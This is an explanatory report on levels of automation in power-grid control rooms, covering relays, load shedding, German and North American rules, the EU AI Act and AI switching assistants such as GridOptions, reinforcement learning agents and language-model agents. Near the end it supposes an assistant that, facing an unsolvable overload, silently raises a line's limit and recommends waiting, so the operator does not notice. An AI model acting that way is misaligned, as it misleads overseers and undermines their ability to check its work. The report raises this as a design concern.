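A protection relay measures current and voltage at one point on the grid and orders a breaker to open when the readings indicate a fault, such as a short circuit. Most modern relays reach that decision in about 5 milliseconds, and some newer designs in 2, according to Dagle and Schoenwald (2021), in *Electricity Transmission System Research and Development*. The breaker then clears the fault within a few cycles of the alternating current (about 17 milliseconds each in North America). A slower response could destroy equipment or make the grid unstable.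 Engineers give some relays a deliberate delay so that the one nearest the fault acts first. An alarm informs the operator after the breaker has opened, which puts relays at level 7.

Underfrequency load shedding uses relays to cut off customers when generation falls well short of demand. A shortage slows the generators, and the grid's frequency falls with them. If the frequency falls too far, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Suppose a storm splits off a region with 10,000 MW of demand and only 9,000 MW of generation. If each step of the scheme cuts 5% of the original demand, two steps restore the balance.

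The relays usually act within about a second of the frequency crossing a threshold. In North America, the first cuts come before the frequency has dropped from 60 hertz to 59. German schemes can cut up to half of demand, according to *Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung*, a 2020 paper from VDE, Germany's electrical engineering association. These schemes are also at level 7. Operators cut off customers by hand only as a last resort, but in this emergency the relays do it without an operator's approval.

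Automatic generation control corrects smaller imbalances. North America has about 100 balancing areas, each responsible for matching its own supply and demand. About every four seconds, a program in each area's control centre collects the measurements it needs to calculate the area control error:

area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + bias × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

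The bias is the number of megawatts the area should contribute for each hertz of deviation. Suppose an area with a bias of 500 MW per hertz exports 80 MW less than planned while the frequency is 59.98 hertz. Its error is −80 + 500 × (−0.02), or −90 MW, so the program signals the participating power stations to produce about 90 MW more.

The operator can look up these adjustments but gets no message about each one, so the nearest level is 8. Governors, which respond before the control centre does, don't report their individual corrections to the grid operator and are closer to level 10. They also provide a fallback if the control centre loses all communication. Dagle and Schoenwald expect that power stations would then keep running at their last settings and the governors would share out any changes in demand. The risk would grow the longer communication was down.

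### Schemes that wait for a particular loss

A remedial action scheme automatically responds to a specific loss of equipment with an action engineers chose in advance. In the two-line example, a scheme could cut 200 MW at the power stations as soon as either line tripped, while generators nearer the city made up the difference. The two lines could then carry 600 MW in normal operation.

Dagle and Schoenwald describe such a scheme on the Pacific AC Intertie, a group of 500-kilovolt lines between the Pacific Northwest and California. If one of these lines trips when flows are high, power shifts to weaker parallel lines further east and could overload them. The scheme prevents this by cutting output from hydroelectric stations in the north and switching off water pumps on the California aqueduct in the south. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the northwestern grid, can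 also switch on a resistor that absorbs 1,400 MW, usually for half a second, to stop the northern generators from speeding up too much.

The scheme acts in a fraction of a second, but people make the important choices much earlier. Engineers decide which losses it covers and what it should do. Later, an operator or a program arms it if present power flows require it. The action itself is at level 7, but arming could be at almost any level, depending on whether the company lets software do it alone.

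Engineers can't foresee every combination of failures, and the logic becomes complicated as they add cases. Dagle and Schoenwald suggest research into schemes that respond instead to the phase angle between the two ends of a transmission path. This angle measures how far apart the alternating currents' cycles are, and a rapid change can signal instability. Such a scheme could work regardless of which line had failed.

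### Where operators still choose

Distribution lines often have reclosers, which open when they detect a fault and close again after a short pause. Many faults, such as a branch brushing against a wire, have cleared by then. If a fault persists, other equipment can isolate the damaged section and restore power to the rest of the line.

Some German companies use three-point automation to restore power after a fault. They install remote controls and fault indicators at the normally open switch between two stretches of line and at a substation about halfway along each stretch. The indicators show which section is damaged. The control system can then disconnect that section, and closing the normally open switch restores power to customers beyond it. Where the equipment does all this itself, it is at level 7. Elsewhere an operator restores power by remote control.

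Contingency analysis is highly automated, but the operator has to find the remedy for any overload it predicts. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, by Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), reports that American operators often underuse switching because their usual tools don't calculate how to reconfigure the grid. Warnings can also be misleading, because companies often calculate operating limits with a simplified model of each substation and then check for violations with a detailed one. Differences between the models can cause false alarms or hide real problems.

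Congestion management software goes further and suggests how to relieve an overloaded line. In Germany, it proposes which generators should change their output, and an operator typically gives final approval. This is level 4 if the operator then sends the orders, and the approval level if the software sends them.

Ordinary switching over SCADA fits the original 1978 definition of level 1. An operator can also start a switching programme, a stored sequence of steps that equipment carries out without further approval. None of the ten levels fits this well, because a person has made all the choices and a computer does nearly all the work.

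| Function | Typical response time | Stages automated | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | About 5 milliseconds to decide | All four | 7 |
| Underfrequency load shedding | About a second | All four | 7 |
| Governors | Seconds | All four | 10 |
| Automatic generation control | New measurements about every four seconds | All four | 8 |
| Remedial action schemes, once armed | Fraction of a second | All four | 7 |
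| Automatic fault isolation and restoration | Seconds to minutes | All four | 7 |
| Congestion management | Minutes or longer | Acquisition, analysis and part of selection | 4 or 5 |
| Switching programmes | Minutes | Mainly implementation | No good match |
| Contingency analysis | Every 5 to 15 minutes | Acquisition and analysis | 1, because it suggests no action |
| Manual switching over SCADA | Minutes to hours | Acquisition and sending the command | 1 |

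None of these functions normally works at the veto level, where automation acts unless someone stops it. A likely reason is that the fast functions act before anyone could object, while the slow ones leave operators enough time to give approval. An AI assistant at the veto level would therefore be unfamiliar to most operators, even though they already work with automation at levels 7 to 10.

### Decisions made at design time

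The highest levels in the table belong to functions that follow a rule people set and approved in advance. A protection engineer chooses the current at which a relay trips and how long it waits, then tests those settings against simulated faults. When lightning strikes years later, the relay applies those settings to a new measurement and trips without anyone's approval.

Speed is only one reason companies automate these functions. An operator could correct small imbalances by telephoning power stations every few minutes, though less well than a program that acts every few seconds. The task also suits automation because it is repetitive and has a measurable target. Cassiadoro and colleagues think repetitive tasks are good candidates for at least partial automation because bored people are more likely to make mistakes.

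A fixed rule is easier to test than a choice among many switching actions, but it still depends on what its designers expected. A relay responds to local conditions, so it can follow its settings perfectly and still make a regional emergency worse.

Dagle and Schoenwald find that most grid controls are either fast devices, such as relays, that use only local information, or control-centre software that covers the whole network but is slower and depends on people to act. Better sensors and fast electronic equipment now make it feasible to control large areas in anywhere from under a second to tens of seconds. Operators could rarely approve each action at that speed, so they would have to approve the rules beforehand.

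### Germany's six levels

VDE proposed six levels of autonomy for running a grid, adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars. A 2021 conference paper of the same title presented them again. The examples here come from VDE's classification of control-room practice in 2020.

| German level | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Operators observe the grid and change it by remote control | Manual switching |
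| 1: Assistance | Software provides information (1a) or suggests actions (1b) | Contingency analysis (1a), congestion management (1b) |
| 2: Partial automation | An operator starts a function, which then needs no further approval | Switching programmes |
| 3: Conditional automation | A function starts itself when a preset condition occurs | Relays, load shedding, automatic generation control |
| 4: High automation | The grid runs itself normally and in common faults, and operators help with rare disturbances | None |
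| 5: Full automation | People set goals and rules and start the system, but no operator is necessary | None |

This scale makes the role of advance decisions clearer than the ten levels do. At level 3, the operator defines the condition that will start the function. The scale also includes switching programmes. But levels 0 to 3 describe individual functions, while levels 4 and 5 describe the whole grid, so a company could automate one function as far as possible without moving it above level 3.

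The German scale also leaves out the distinction that matters most for an AI assistant. Level 1b covers both an assistant that only suggests an action and one that carries it out after approval, and the scale has no separate level for one that acts unless the operator objects. A company that adopted these levels would still have to specify whether the assistant acts when the operator doesn't respond.

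VDE expected congestion management to move from level 1b to level 3 by about 2030. Software would then sometimes search for switching actions and changes in generation and carry them out without individual approval. VDE also wanted to automate the slower reserves that operators activated manually. It did not expect whole transmission grids to reach level 4 within ten years. A team was updating the levels and the plan in 2024, according to the conference talk *Aktuelle Ergebnisse zur Aktualisierung der Roadmap Netzautomatisierung* (2024).

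The main economic argument for more automation is that existing lines could carry more power, and the same argument applies to fast remedial actions in general. VDE adds that a more complicated grid makes human error more likely, so more automation could make supply more secure.

Level 4 would also create the problem Bainbridge described, because operators would take over only during rare disturbances. VDE requires a fallback for when automation fails, and lists trained operators, backup automation and safe operating states as options. It does not specify what training the operators would need.

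*The Future Role of Human Operators in Highly Automated Electric Power Systems*, a 2019 literature review by Prostejovsky, Brosinsky and colleagues, examines whether a grid with faster and more complicated behaviour will still need human guidance. It considers which operating states will still require human help and recommends designs for software that supports operators' decisions. Considering operating states has an advantage over assigning each function a permanent level of automation, because a switching assistant might reasonably have more authority on a quiet afternoon than during a storm, or more during the storm if there were no time to ask an operator.

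### Counting what machines do

Haass, Warrender and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories tried to measure how automation changes from minute to minute. In *Toward an objective measure of automation for the electric grid* (2015), they analysed 31 days of control-room logs from a distribution company in the northeastern United States. They used keywords to identify actions by people and machines, then calculated the machines' share of all actions in ten-minute windows.

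The share was high and stable for several days until a snowstorm struck on the ninth. It then swung repeatedly between high and low as equipment isolated faults and operators worked to restore power. In one outage, a recloser failed and an upstream breaker opened automatically. Operators carried out two remote switching operations, and power returned about two and a quarter hours after the failure.

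The results show that a control room's reliance on automation can change quickly, but they don't show who made the decisions, because the logs held no usable information about how actions were selected. The measure also counted some alarms as machine actions, so the machines' share rose when an operator's switching triggered alarms. A computer that issued many warnings could score higher than one that chose the right breaker and issued few. The researchers had to assume that every action lasted five minutes.

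### Who has authority over the grid

A company can automate an action without giving up responsibility for it. In North America, NERC's standard PER-003 requires companies to staff their real-time transmission desks with certified operators. TOP-001 requires the transmission company to act, or order others to act, to keep its area reliable. Recipients must follow such an order unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

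NERC defines these orders as commands from operating personnel. Software may open its own company's breaker, but under that definition a neighbouring company does not have to treat a message from the software as an order. TOP-001 also gives operators authority over planned outages of monitoring and control equipment, so they can refuse to let a technician take a tool offline during a difficult hour.

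Another standard, PER-005, requires companies to list the tasks that affect reliability and train operators to perform them. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that some of these tasks are so rare that an operator may never do them in a career, but must still be able to. Automating more of the work would increase the number of such tasks.

NERC regulates remedial action schemes mainly before they act. A company must submit a new or functionally changed scheme to the reliability coordinator for review before putting it into service, and planners must evaluate it again at least every five years. This process suits schemes with fixed logic, but it would be harder to apply to software whose choices changed whenever its developers retrained it.

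The EU's system operation guideline, a 2017 European Commission regulation, makes each transmission system operator responsible for preparing and activating remedial actions. Staff who run the grid in real time must be certified before working unsupervised, and companies must coordinate actions that affect their neighbours. The guideline doesn't require a person to choose every action, and it requires automatic control for part of frequency restoration.

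German grid companies keep control more strictly separate. Their control systems exchange measurements and messages, but a transmission company's system does not directly operate a distribution company's equipment. The company that will carry out a command always checks it first, which takes time but reduces the risk that two networks will make conflicting changes.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds rules that depend on what an AI system is for. Its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Netzleittechnik*, a VDE study by Stiasny, Mirz and colleagues (2025), says it is unclear whether every use of AI in critical infrastructure belongs in that category. It also warns that the Act's definition of AI could cover much ordinary software. But the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely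 by people, so a conventional relay should fall outside the definition.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Under its recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant only for user assistance, performance optimisation or automation do not qualify.

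Software that opens busbar couplers probably falls inside the high-risk category if the company selling it intends it to prevent overloads that could damage equipment or injure people, but it may fall outside if its only intended purpose is to reduce the cost of changing power station output. Much switching software would do both, so its category may depend on how the word "solely" is interpreted. The legal category therefore doesn't follow the level of automation. Software that acts alone to save money could face fewer duties than software that only advises operators on how to prevent an accident.

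Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although Skitka's experiments suggest that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The necessary measures depend on the system's risk, autonomy and use.

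Article 14 does not generally require approval before each action. It requires confirmation by two people for certain uses of remote biometric identification, but not for electricity. A grid assistant at the veto level could therefore comply if operators had a real opportunity to understand and stop it, though a two-minute window during a storm might not be enough.

These duties do not apply yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the Act's listed areas, which include electricity supply. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws. The original date for the listed areas was 2 August 2026, so grid companies have 16 more months to prepare, but VDE still described important parts of the Act as vague in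 a 2026 call for experts.

### Guidance for control rooms

Stiasny and colleagues recommend that companies start with uses of AI where mistakes have minor consequences or where people can easily check the results. They propose that a company define testable requirements, develop the model, test it against those requirements and then monitor it in service. The company should freeze the model's parameters after testing and keep a fallback ready in case the grid changes so much that the requirements no longer fit.

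In one example, an AI algorithm searches for protection relay settings that would work well together across a network. Before loading the new settings, engineers simulate faults to check whether the right relays would trip. AI can therefore help design a function at level 7 without making any decisions while the grid is running. Its mistakes could still matter, but engineers have time to look for them before a real fault occurs.

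For AI that supports operators during live operation, Stiasny and colleagues want qualified staff to keep the final decision and be trained to judge the AI's recommendations. The approval level clearly meets that condition. At the veto level, a company would have to decide whether letting the time run out counts as a decision.

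## AI assistants for grid switching, placed on the scale

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and much of Germany's, already uses a tool called GridOptions in a control room to propose switching plans. It is one of the first tools of its kind in use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes AI decision support in such control rooms as still in its infancy. Researchers are also training agents to switch simulated grids and connecting language models to programs that calculate power flows. All of these systems could propose opening a busbar coupler, but they leave different parts of the work to the operator.

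### How GridOptions builds a shortlist

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version. It covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid, where new solar parks have changed the usual pattern of flows, and can reconfigure nine substations. Every evening, operators check whether the grid is likely to stay within its limits the next day. GridOptions takes the same grid model and the forecasts of generation and demand, and has about an hour to look for busbar couplers that operators could open to prevent overloads. It works in five steps:

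1. It calculates the flows for every permitted configuration at every time of day, both with all equipment in service and after each possible loss. To save time, it uses a simplified calculation that ignores voltage problems, and it considers only configurations with at most three open couplers.
2. It keeps the configurations that stay within limits for longest, and makes sure there are several to choose from at any time.
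3. It joins these configurations into plans for the whole day.
4. It groups the plans by the substations they change and picks a few from each group, such as the one with the lowest line loading and the one with the fewest changes. This usually leaves 20 to 30 plans.
5. It checks those plans with the full power-flow program that operators already use.

The third step has to weigh aims against each other, such as making few changes and keeping couplers closed. Suppose the grid is safe all day with one coupler open, but safe with every coupler closed only before 10:00 and after 16:00. One plan leaves the coupler open for all 24 hours. Another opens it at 10:00 and closes it at 16:00, which takes two changes but leaves it open for only six hours. If a change counts as much as five hours with an open coupler, the first plan has a penalty of 24 and the second has a penalty of 2 × 5 + 6 = 16, so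 the second is better. If a change counts as much as ten hours, the second plan's penalty rises to 26 and the first is better. GridOptions tries many random sets of weights, rather than having operators choose them, and keeps the best plans for each set, so the list contains plans that suit different priorities.

The operator sees a table that compares the plans hour by hour. It gives the highest line loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers, and marks high loadings in yellow or red. The operator can also open the detailed results for any hour, or a drawing of a substation's new switch positions. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%.

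For action selection, GridOptions is near level 3, where the computer narrows the options to a few and the operator chooses. It offers twenty or thirty plans, which is more than a few, but level 2 would mean showing every option, and level 4 would mean recommending one. Information acquisition and analysis are almost fully automatic. Action implementation is manual, because the operator orders the switching.

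In its first deployment, the tool did less than this. The full calculation could take too long, and operators would have had to understand a new set of unfamiliar plans every day. TenneT therefore used a fixed shortlist, which it would update perhaps once a month after going through new plans with the operators. Each evening, the software only calculated how the listed plans would perform the next day. The level number does not reflect that operators had helped to narrow the options weeks before choosing one.

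### What a shortlist can leave out

An operator who relies on a shortlist will not see a good plan that the search has missed. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with data from TenneT's grid in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*. They judged each plan by its highest line loading after any single loss, the most couplers open at once, the number of changes and the hours away from the standard configuration. They looked for every plan that could not be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. Both plans in the coupler example would qualify if their line loadings were equal, because one has fewer changes and the other spends fewer hours away from the standard configuration.

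With 100 configurations to choose from in each of 24 hours, there are 10<sup>48</sup> possible plans, too many to check one by one. But operators want few changes, and there are only 277 ways to divide a day into periods if the configuration changes at most twice. For each period, the software can look up which configuration has the lowest peak loading. Using this shortcut, Groeneveld and colleagues found all the best compromises for a very congested day in under three minutes, after calculating the flows in advance.

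They compared the result with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and combines promising plans. The search missed plans that needed little switching and had no overloads in the simplified calculation. They did not test GridOptions, but its random weights do not guarantee a complete list of plans either. Two assistants at level 3 can therefore give the operator very different choices.

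Developers can also deliberately narrow an assistant's options. Researchers from TenneT and the grid company Elia showed proposed configurations to operators and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) turned the answers into rules for the software in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*. These rules should remove many impractical suggestions. But if an operator rejects a configuration because of a temporary problem and the reason becomes a permanent rule, later operators may never see that option.

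Even with a longer list of rules, operators would need to keep checking switching plans for some time. The German research project *InnOpTEM* developed four ways to include switching in congestion management and found that they could reduce changes to power station output. Operators would still have to check the plans extensively for busbar faults, short-circuit currents and power shifting into lower-voltage networks.

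### What operators made of GridOptions

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. Each did 11 small tasks in the control room. Four operators needed no help, two asked about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. Three operators then used the tool freely and rated it as easy to use and undemanding, though the researchers had picked two of them because they had done very well on the tasks. Trust among all eight was moderate, averaging 69 out of 100.

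The operators first looked at the default plan, which keeps every coupler closed, and found the overloaded hours and lines. They then added the proposed plans to the table. This order makes sense given the icing experiment, in which wrong commands harmed pilots' performance more than wrong descriptions of the problem did.

The evaluation included no poor plans, so we can't tell from it whether operators would notice one. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing of the exact switching steps because they already knew them. Experience may explain this, but airline crews also skip checks that rarely find an error.

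*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a broader test that measures operators' trust and mental effort as well as how usable they find a tool. The test's developers tried it on early software that recommended responses to contingencies. A similar test of GridOptions could include some deliberately bad plans.

### Agents that practise on a simulated grid

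GridOptions searches for plans using calculated flows. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. It receives the state of a simulated grid, takes an action and gets a reward for results such as keeping lines within their limits. Over many simulated days, training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Training can take a lot of computing, but a trained agent can choose an action quickly.

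France's RTE encouraged this research with a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) traces how the best entries changed. A leading agent in 2019 first imitated example decisions, then learned by trial and error. Later agents trained on progressively harder problems or searched several moves ahead, as a chess program does.

The same work tests an agent of this second sort, modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero, on a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. It uses 1,004 scenarios, each lasting 8,064 steps, or four weeks at five minutes per step, and keeps a tenth of them for testing. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) includes a larger grid with 118 buses, the points where lines, generators or customers connect. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and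 Dispatch Control* (2026) combines switching with changes in power station output. Researchers at MIT, RTE and Britain's National Grid ESO have built RL2Grid, a newer set of test problems for such agents.

*Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning* reports its agent's average reward, how many steps the agent kept the grid running, and how many milliseconds it took to decide. It compares the agent with random choices and, on the smaller grids, with a program that simulates every candidate action one step ahead. These are reasonable ways to compare controllers, but they don't measure whether an operator could follow the agent's decisions or take over from it.

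In the simulator, the agent handles all four stages, with no operator to consult or inform. This corresponds to level 10, but a trained agent has no fixed level. A company could treat its choices as suggestions, carry them out only if an operator approves, or carry them out unless an operator vetoes them.

An agent may also perform better or worse at a different level. Suppose it opens one coupler at 14:00 because it plans to open another at 14:05. In the simulator, both actions happen. At the approval level, an operator might approve the first and then be on the phone when the second request arrives. The grid would then stay in a state that the agent had planned to last only five minutes. A high score in a contest is therefore weak evidence that the same agent would be a good adviser, unless its developers also test it with an operator who answers late or refuses.

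Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal by Marot and others for an agent that alerts the operator in advance when it has little confidence in its actions. The level of automation would then change during a shift, and the operator would tend to take over in the hardest conditions, as the crew of Air France 447 did, but with some warning, which that crew did not have.

Researchers at the German university FAU are testing similar ideas on lower-voltage grids. In their *GridAssist* project, they are developing assistants to locate faults, choose switching actions and restore power. They recreate real disturbances from field data and test the assistants on them in a real-time simulation.

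### Language models that run power-flow studies

A language model can turn an ordinary request, such as "find a way to relieve this line", into a series of calculations. Even strong models are unreliable at doing those calculations themselves, so developers let them call a solver, a program that computes the power flows.

In *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026) measured the difference this makes. They work for Grid Agents and tested its system, Grid Studio, among others. They collected 519 tasks from eight existing benchmarks, on networks of 4 to 9,241 buses. Some tasks require a single calculation. In others, the system must first work out what to change, for instance by finding the most heavily loaded line. Seven of the 519 come from RL2Grid and concern switching after two simultaneous outages.

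Half of the score depends only on whether the answer is correct. The other half also requires records that the system ran the right study on the right grid, because a system can get the right number from memory or by studying the wrong state of the grid.

| System | Average score | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grid Studio | 99.9% | 13.9 seconds |
| Power-Agent, a coding agent with power-system tools | 99.4% | 16.8 seconds |
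| Codex CLI, a general coding agent | 99.4% | 21.6 seconds |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 85.4% | 22.0 seconds |
| GPT-6.1 Sol without tools | 40.8% | 58.2 seconds |
| Fable 5.1 without tools | 28.3% | 162.5 seconds |

Codex CLI ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, so tools raised the same model's score from about 41% to 99%. No model without tools solved more than two of the seven switching tasks. The systems with tools differed most on large networks. Grid Studio passed 108 of the 109 tasks with more than 2,000 buses, Codex CLI passed 90, and Claude Code passed 74.

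These scores show that language model systems can run single studies very reliably. None of the 519 tasks has several stages, so the scores do not show how well a system would manage a long study in which each result determines the next step. Grid Studio is also meant for deciding where new power stations and customers can connect, not for live switching. Its studies pause at certain points for an engineer to decide, and Huang and colleagues cite Parasuraman and colleagues' four-stage model for this feature.

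Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, trained a language model specifically for switching. In their scenarios, a company disconnects lines in a planned shutoff to reduce the risk of wildfire. The model may disconnect at most three more lines to reduce overloads and avoid cutting off customers. They first trained it to imitate the solutions of an optimisation program, using part of a set of 200 scenarios and keeping the rest for testing. They then trained it on 440 pairs of plans to prefer the plan in each pair that kept voltages closer to normal.

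Ordinary software checks that each plan is readable, uses only available lines and opens no more than the permitted number. The system can also generate several plans and keep the one that scores best in a power-flow calculation. If none passes the checks, it uses a safe default such as doing nothing.

On a 118-bus test grid, plans from the original GPT-4.1 mini made the full power-flow calculation fail in half of the scenarios. Training reduced this to under 10%. Plans from a small conventional neural network caused failures even less often, but were occasionally much more expensive. GPT-4.1 mini dates from April 2025, so its failure rate is weak evidence of what current models could do.

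The model received a description of which lines were out and which it could open, but no numerical data about the grid. Its explanation of its choice could therefore not draw on the actual flows, so an operator would have to consult the separate calculation for those.

*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how RTE connected language model agents to its own simulation software. One agent would propose a plan for a study, and other agents would carry it out once the user approved it. In early tests, including some on grids of the size RTE runs, an agent loaded a network, set up an N-1 analysis and retrieved the results. Picault and Goubet say such agents still need better planning, error recovery and access control before operational use. They also want a person to approve critical actions before the agent takes them, as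 developers of language model agents often do.

Stage by stage, the assistants compare as follows:

| Assistant | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Action selection | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | Automatic, from fixed sources | Automatic | Level 3 | Manual |
| Reinforcement learning agent in a simulator | Automatic | Automatic | Level 10 | Level 10 |
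| Chehade and Zhu's model | People or other software supply the scenario | Separate solver | Level 4 | Manual |
| Grid Studio | The agent chooses which studies to run | Solver calculates, agent interprets | Up to level 4, depending on the request | Manual |
| RTE's agents | The agent proposes studies, the user approves | Solver calculates, agent summarises | Mainly comparison of options | Manual |

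### From one-way advice to shared planning

GridOptions gives advice but cannot take any back. TenneT and RTE are among the partners in AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, which is studying how people and software could work more closely. Leyli-abadi and colleagues set out its three modes of interaction:

- **AI-assisted full human control.** Software gathers and interprets information and may suggest actions, but a person carries them out. GridOptions works this way, and the mode roughly covers levels 2 to 4.
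- **Joint human-AI decision-making.** The person and the software can each observe, decide and act, and must keep each other informed. The person may also modify the software's proposals instead of just accepting or rejecting them. No single level describes this.
- **Full AI-based control.** Software carries out simple functions that the operator understands and combines to complete a task. If something goes wrong, the operator can take over in as much detail as necessary. This resembles a switching programme, which has no good match among the ten levels either.

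Leyli-abadi and colleagues think TenneT should move beyond the first mode only after GridOptions has proved reliable, robust and easy to understand.

*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes the project's main grid application as an assistant that recommends responses to congestion in real time and learns from the operator's feedback. The paper also defines a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action takes. If an overload will begin at 14:20 and it takes six minutes to coordinate and open the coupler, the last time to decide is 14:14.

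TenneT has designed closer forms of cooperation for three timeframes. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators to think aloud as they worked during two control room sessions. The operators' decisions depended heavily on how much time was left and how uncertain the forecast was. Forecasts improve closer to real time, but operators have less time to use them.

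| Timeframe | What the operator does | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time, after an outage | Limits the search to one region and a few minutes, then chooses | Searches quickly within those limits | One plan |
| Intraday | Fixes part of a plan, asks for a new search and repeats | Searches for the remaining steps, then monitors the plan | A set of plans with further steps ready if needed |
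| Day ahead | Chooses which weather forecasts to study and compares the results | Tests plans for one forecast against another | Plans for different forecasts, with the decision often left until later |

In the intraday design, the software first warns of an overload and shows some plans. The operator notices that most of the good ones use the same configuration at one substation, locks in that configuration, and asks for a second change to accompany it. The resulting plans still leave some overload if the forecast is wrong, so the operator locks in the configurations at both substations and asks for a third step to keep in reserve. After adopting the plan, the operator tells the software to rerun the studies as forecasts change and warn if the plan stops being good enough.

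This is a design with a prototype screen, and GridOptions does not yet work this way. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based on work at TenneT, reports that forecasts often fail to match what happens, and that operators then have to search several separate systems for a remedy. A prepared next step would save them time.

### Where the ten levels fit

The levels describe a single proposed action well. If Chehade and Zhu's model proposes opening a line, a company can decide whether the operator must send the command, must approve it, or only has a chance to veto it. Everyone in the control room then knows the stage at which the assistant stops.

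Even when planning takes much longer, someone or something eventually has to send a command to each breaker, however the operator and the assistant arrived at the plan. So the company can still usefully ask whether software could send that command without a person's agreement. GridOptions cannot, which is important for its safety.

The levels are much less informative about how the operator and the assistant reached the plan. Sheridan and Verplank wrote them for a single decisive step, which the intraday design lacks. The software finds the first plans, the operator fixes one substation, the software finds a change for another, and the operator asks for a reserve. Each round might be level 3 or level 4, but in later rounds the software chooses within limits that the operator set after seeing its earlier choices, so neither of them selects the plan alone.

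Shneiderman's point that more automation need not mean less human control applies here too. Two operators who each get a single suggestion are both using the assistant at level 4, even if one asked for any solution and the other made far more of the decision by ruling out a substation and allowing only one change.

### Who decides what to look into

An assistant can also influence a decision before it presents any options, by choosing what to study. GridOptions runs the same kinds of study every evening, but a language model agent may choose which equipment losses to simulate, which forecast to use and when to stop. If it never simulates the loss of a certain line, the operator may still receive a plan that looks safe, approve it and order the switching by hand.

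An agent that runs every study still has to leave some results out of its summary. Results for a large grid can be too long for a language model to read at once, so RTE's software filters out the less important limit violations and combines other results, while keeping the details available on request. Filtering is practical, and existing control room software does it with alarms, but an operator who does not know what was removed will not know which details to request.

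*A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, traces these problems to how grid companies grant authority. Companies authorise actions, such as an order or a change of settings, but an agent may receive a goal and then decide what problem to solve, which information to read and which tools to use. The paper adds that the few such agents built for energy systems so far act only on simulators.

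A particular concern is what an agent does when a problem has no solution. Suppose an operator asks an assistant to keep the flow on the 1,000 MW line within its limit, without cutting off customers or changing the output of power stations. The forecast is 1,060 MW, and a repair crew is working on the coupler, so no permitted action is enough. The assistant could report this, or it could treat 1,100 MW as acceptable for a short time and recommend waiting. That recommendation passes if the software checks it against the new limit. The operator has full authority to reject it, but may not realise that the assistant raised the limit.

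A reinforcement learning agent with a fixed list of actions cannot change a limit, because that action is not on its list. Two assistants could therefore have the same level of automation for action selection but carry very different risks.

### What a profile of stages can add

A defender of the scale could reply that the four stages already cover much of this. An agent that decides which studies to run rates high on automation of information acquisition, and one that filters the results rates high on automation of information analysis. A profile would show both, even if the operator makes every final choice.

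A profile describes only one moment, although the reply is right about filtering and the choice of studies. In the intraday design, the work returns from action selection to analysis several times, and the operator's choice in one round determines what the software analyses in the next. A profile also has no row for setting the goal or changing the problem, both of which come before the stages. The assistant that raised the line's limit could therefore have the same profile as one that reported that there was no solution.

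Zhang and colleagues propose a scale from A0 (no agent) to A5 (a supervised agent with broad authority). At A1, the agent may only read information. Higher levels add permission to pose certain problems, then to relax certain constraints, and then to carry out actions within set bounds. The company would review the level whenever the agent's tools or memory changed, because the changed agent would no longer be the system it had tested. For the top two levels, Zhang and colleagues also want regular drills without the agent, to see whether staff can still take over in time.

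This scale covers the changed limit better than the original scale does, but nobody has tested it in a control room. It also rests partly on a doubtful argument by Zhang and colleagues that an agent is ineffective unless it handles the whole cycle, from interpreting a goal to acting and remembering the result. GridOptions handles only a small part of that cycle, but its plans can still relieve congested lines.

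A company could use their idea of permissions without accepting that premise. In the coupler example, it might let an assistant study any overload in its own area and propose switching, but forbid it to change a line's limit or leave out a contingency without asking. The company would still need to choose a level of automation for opening the coupler.

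## Approval or veto: a calculation

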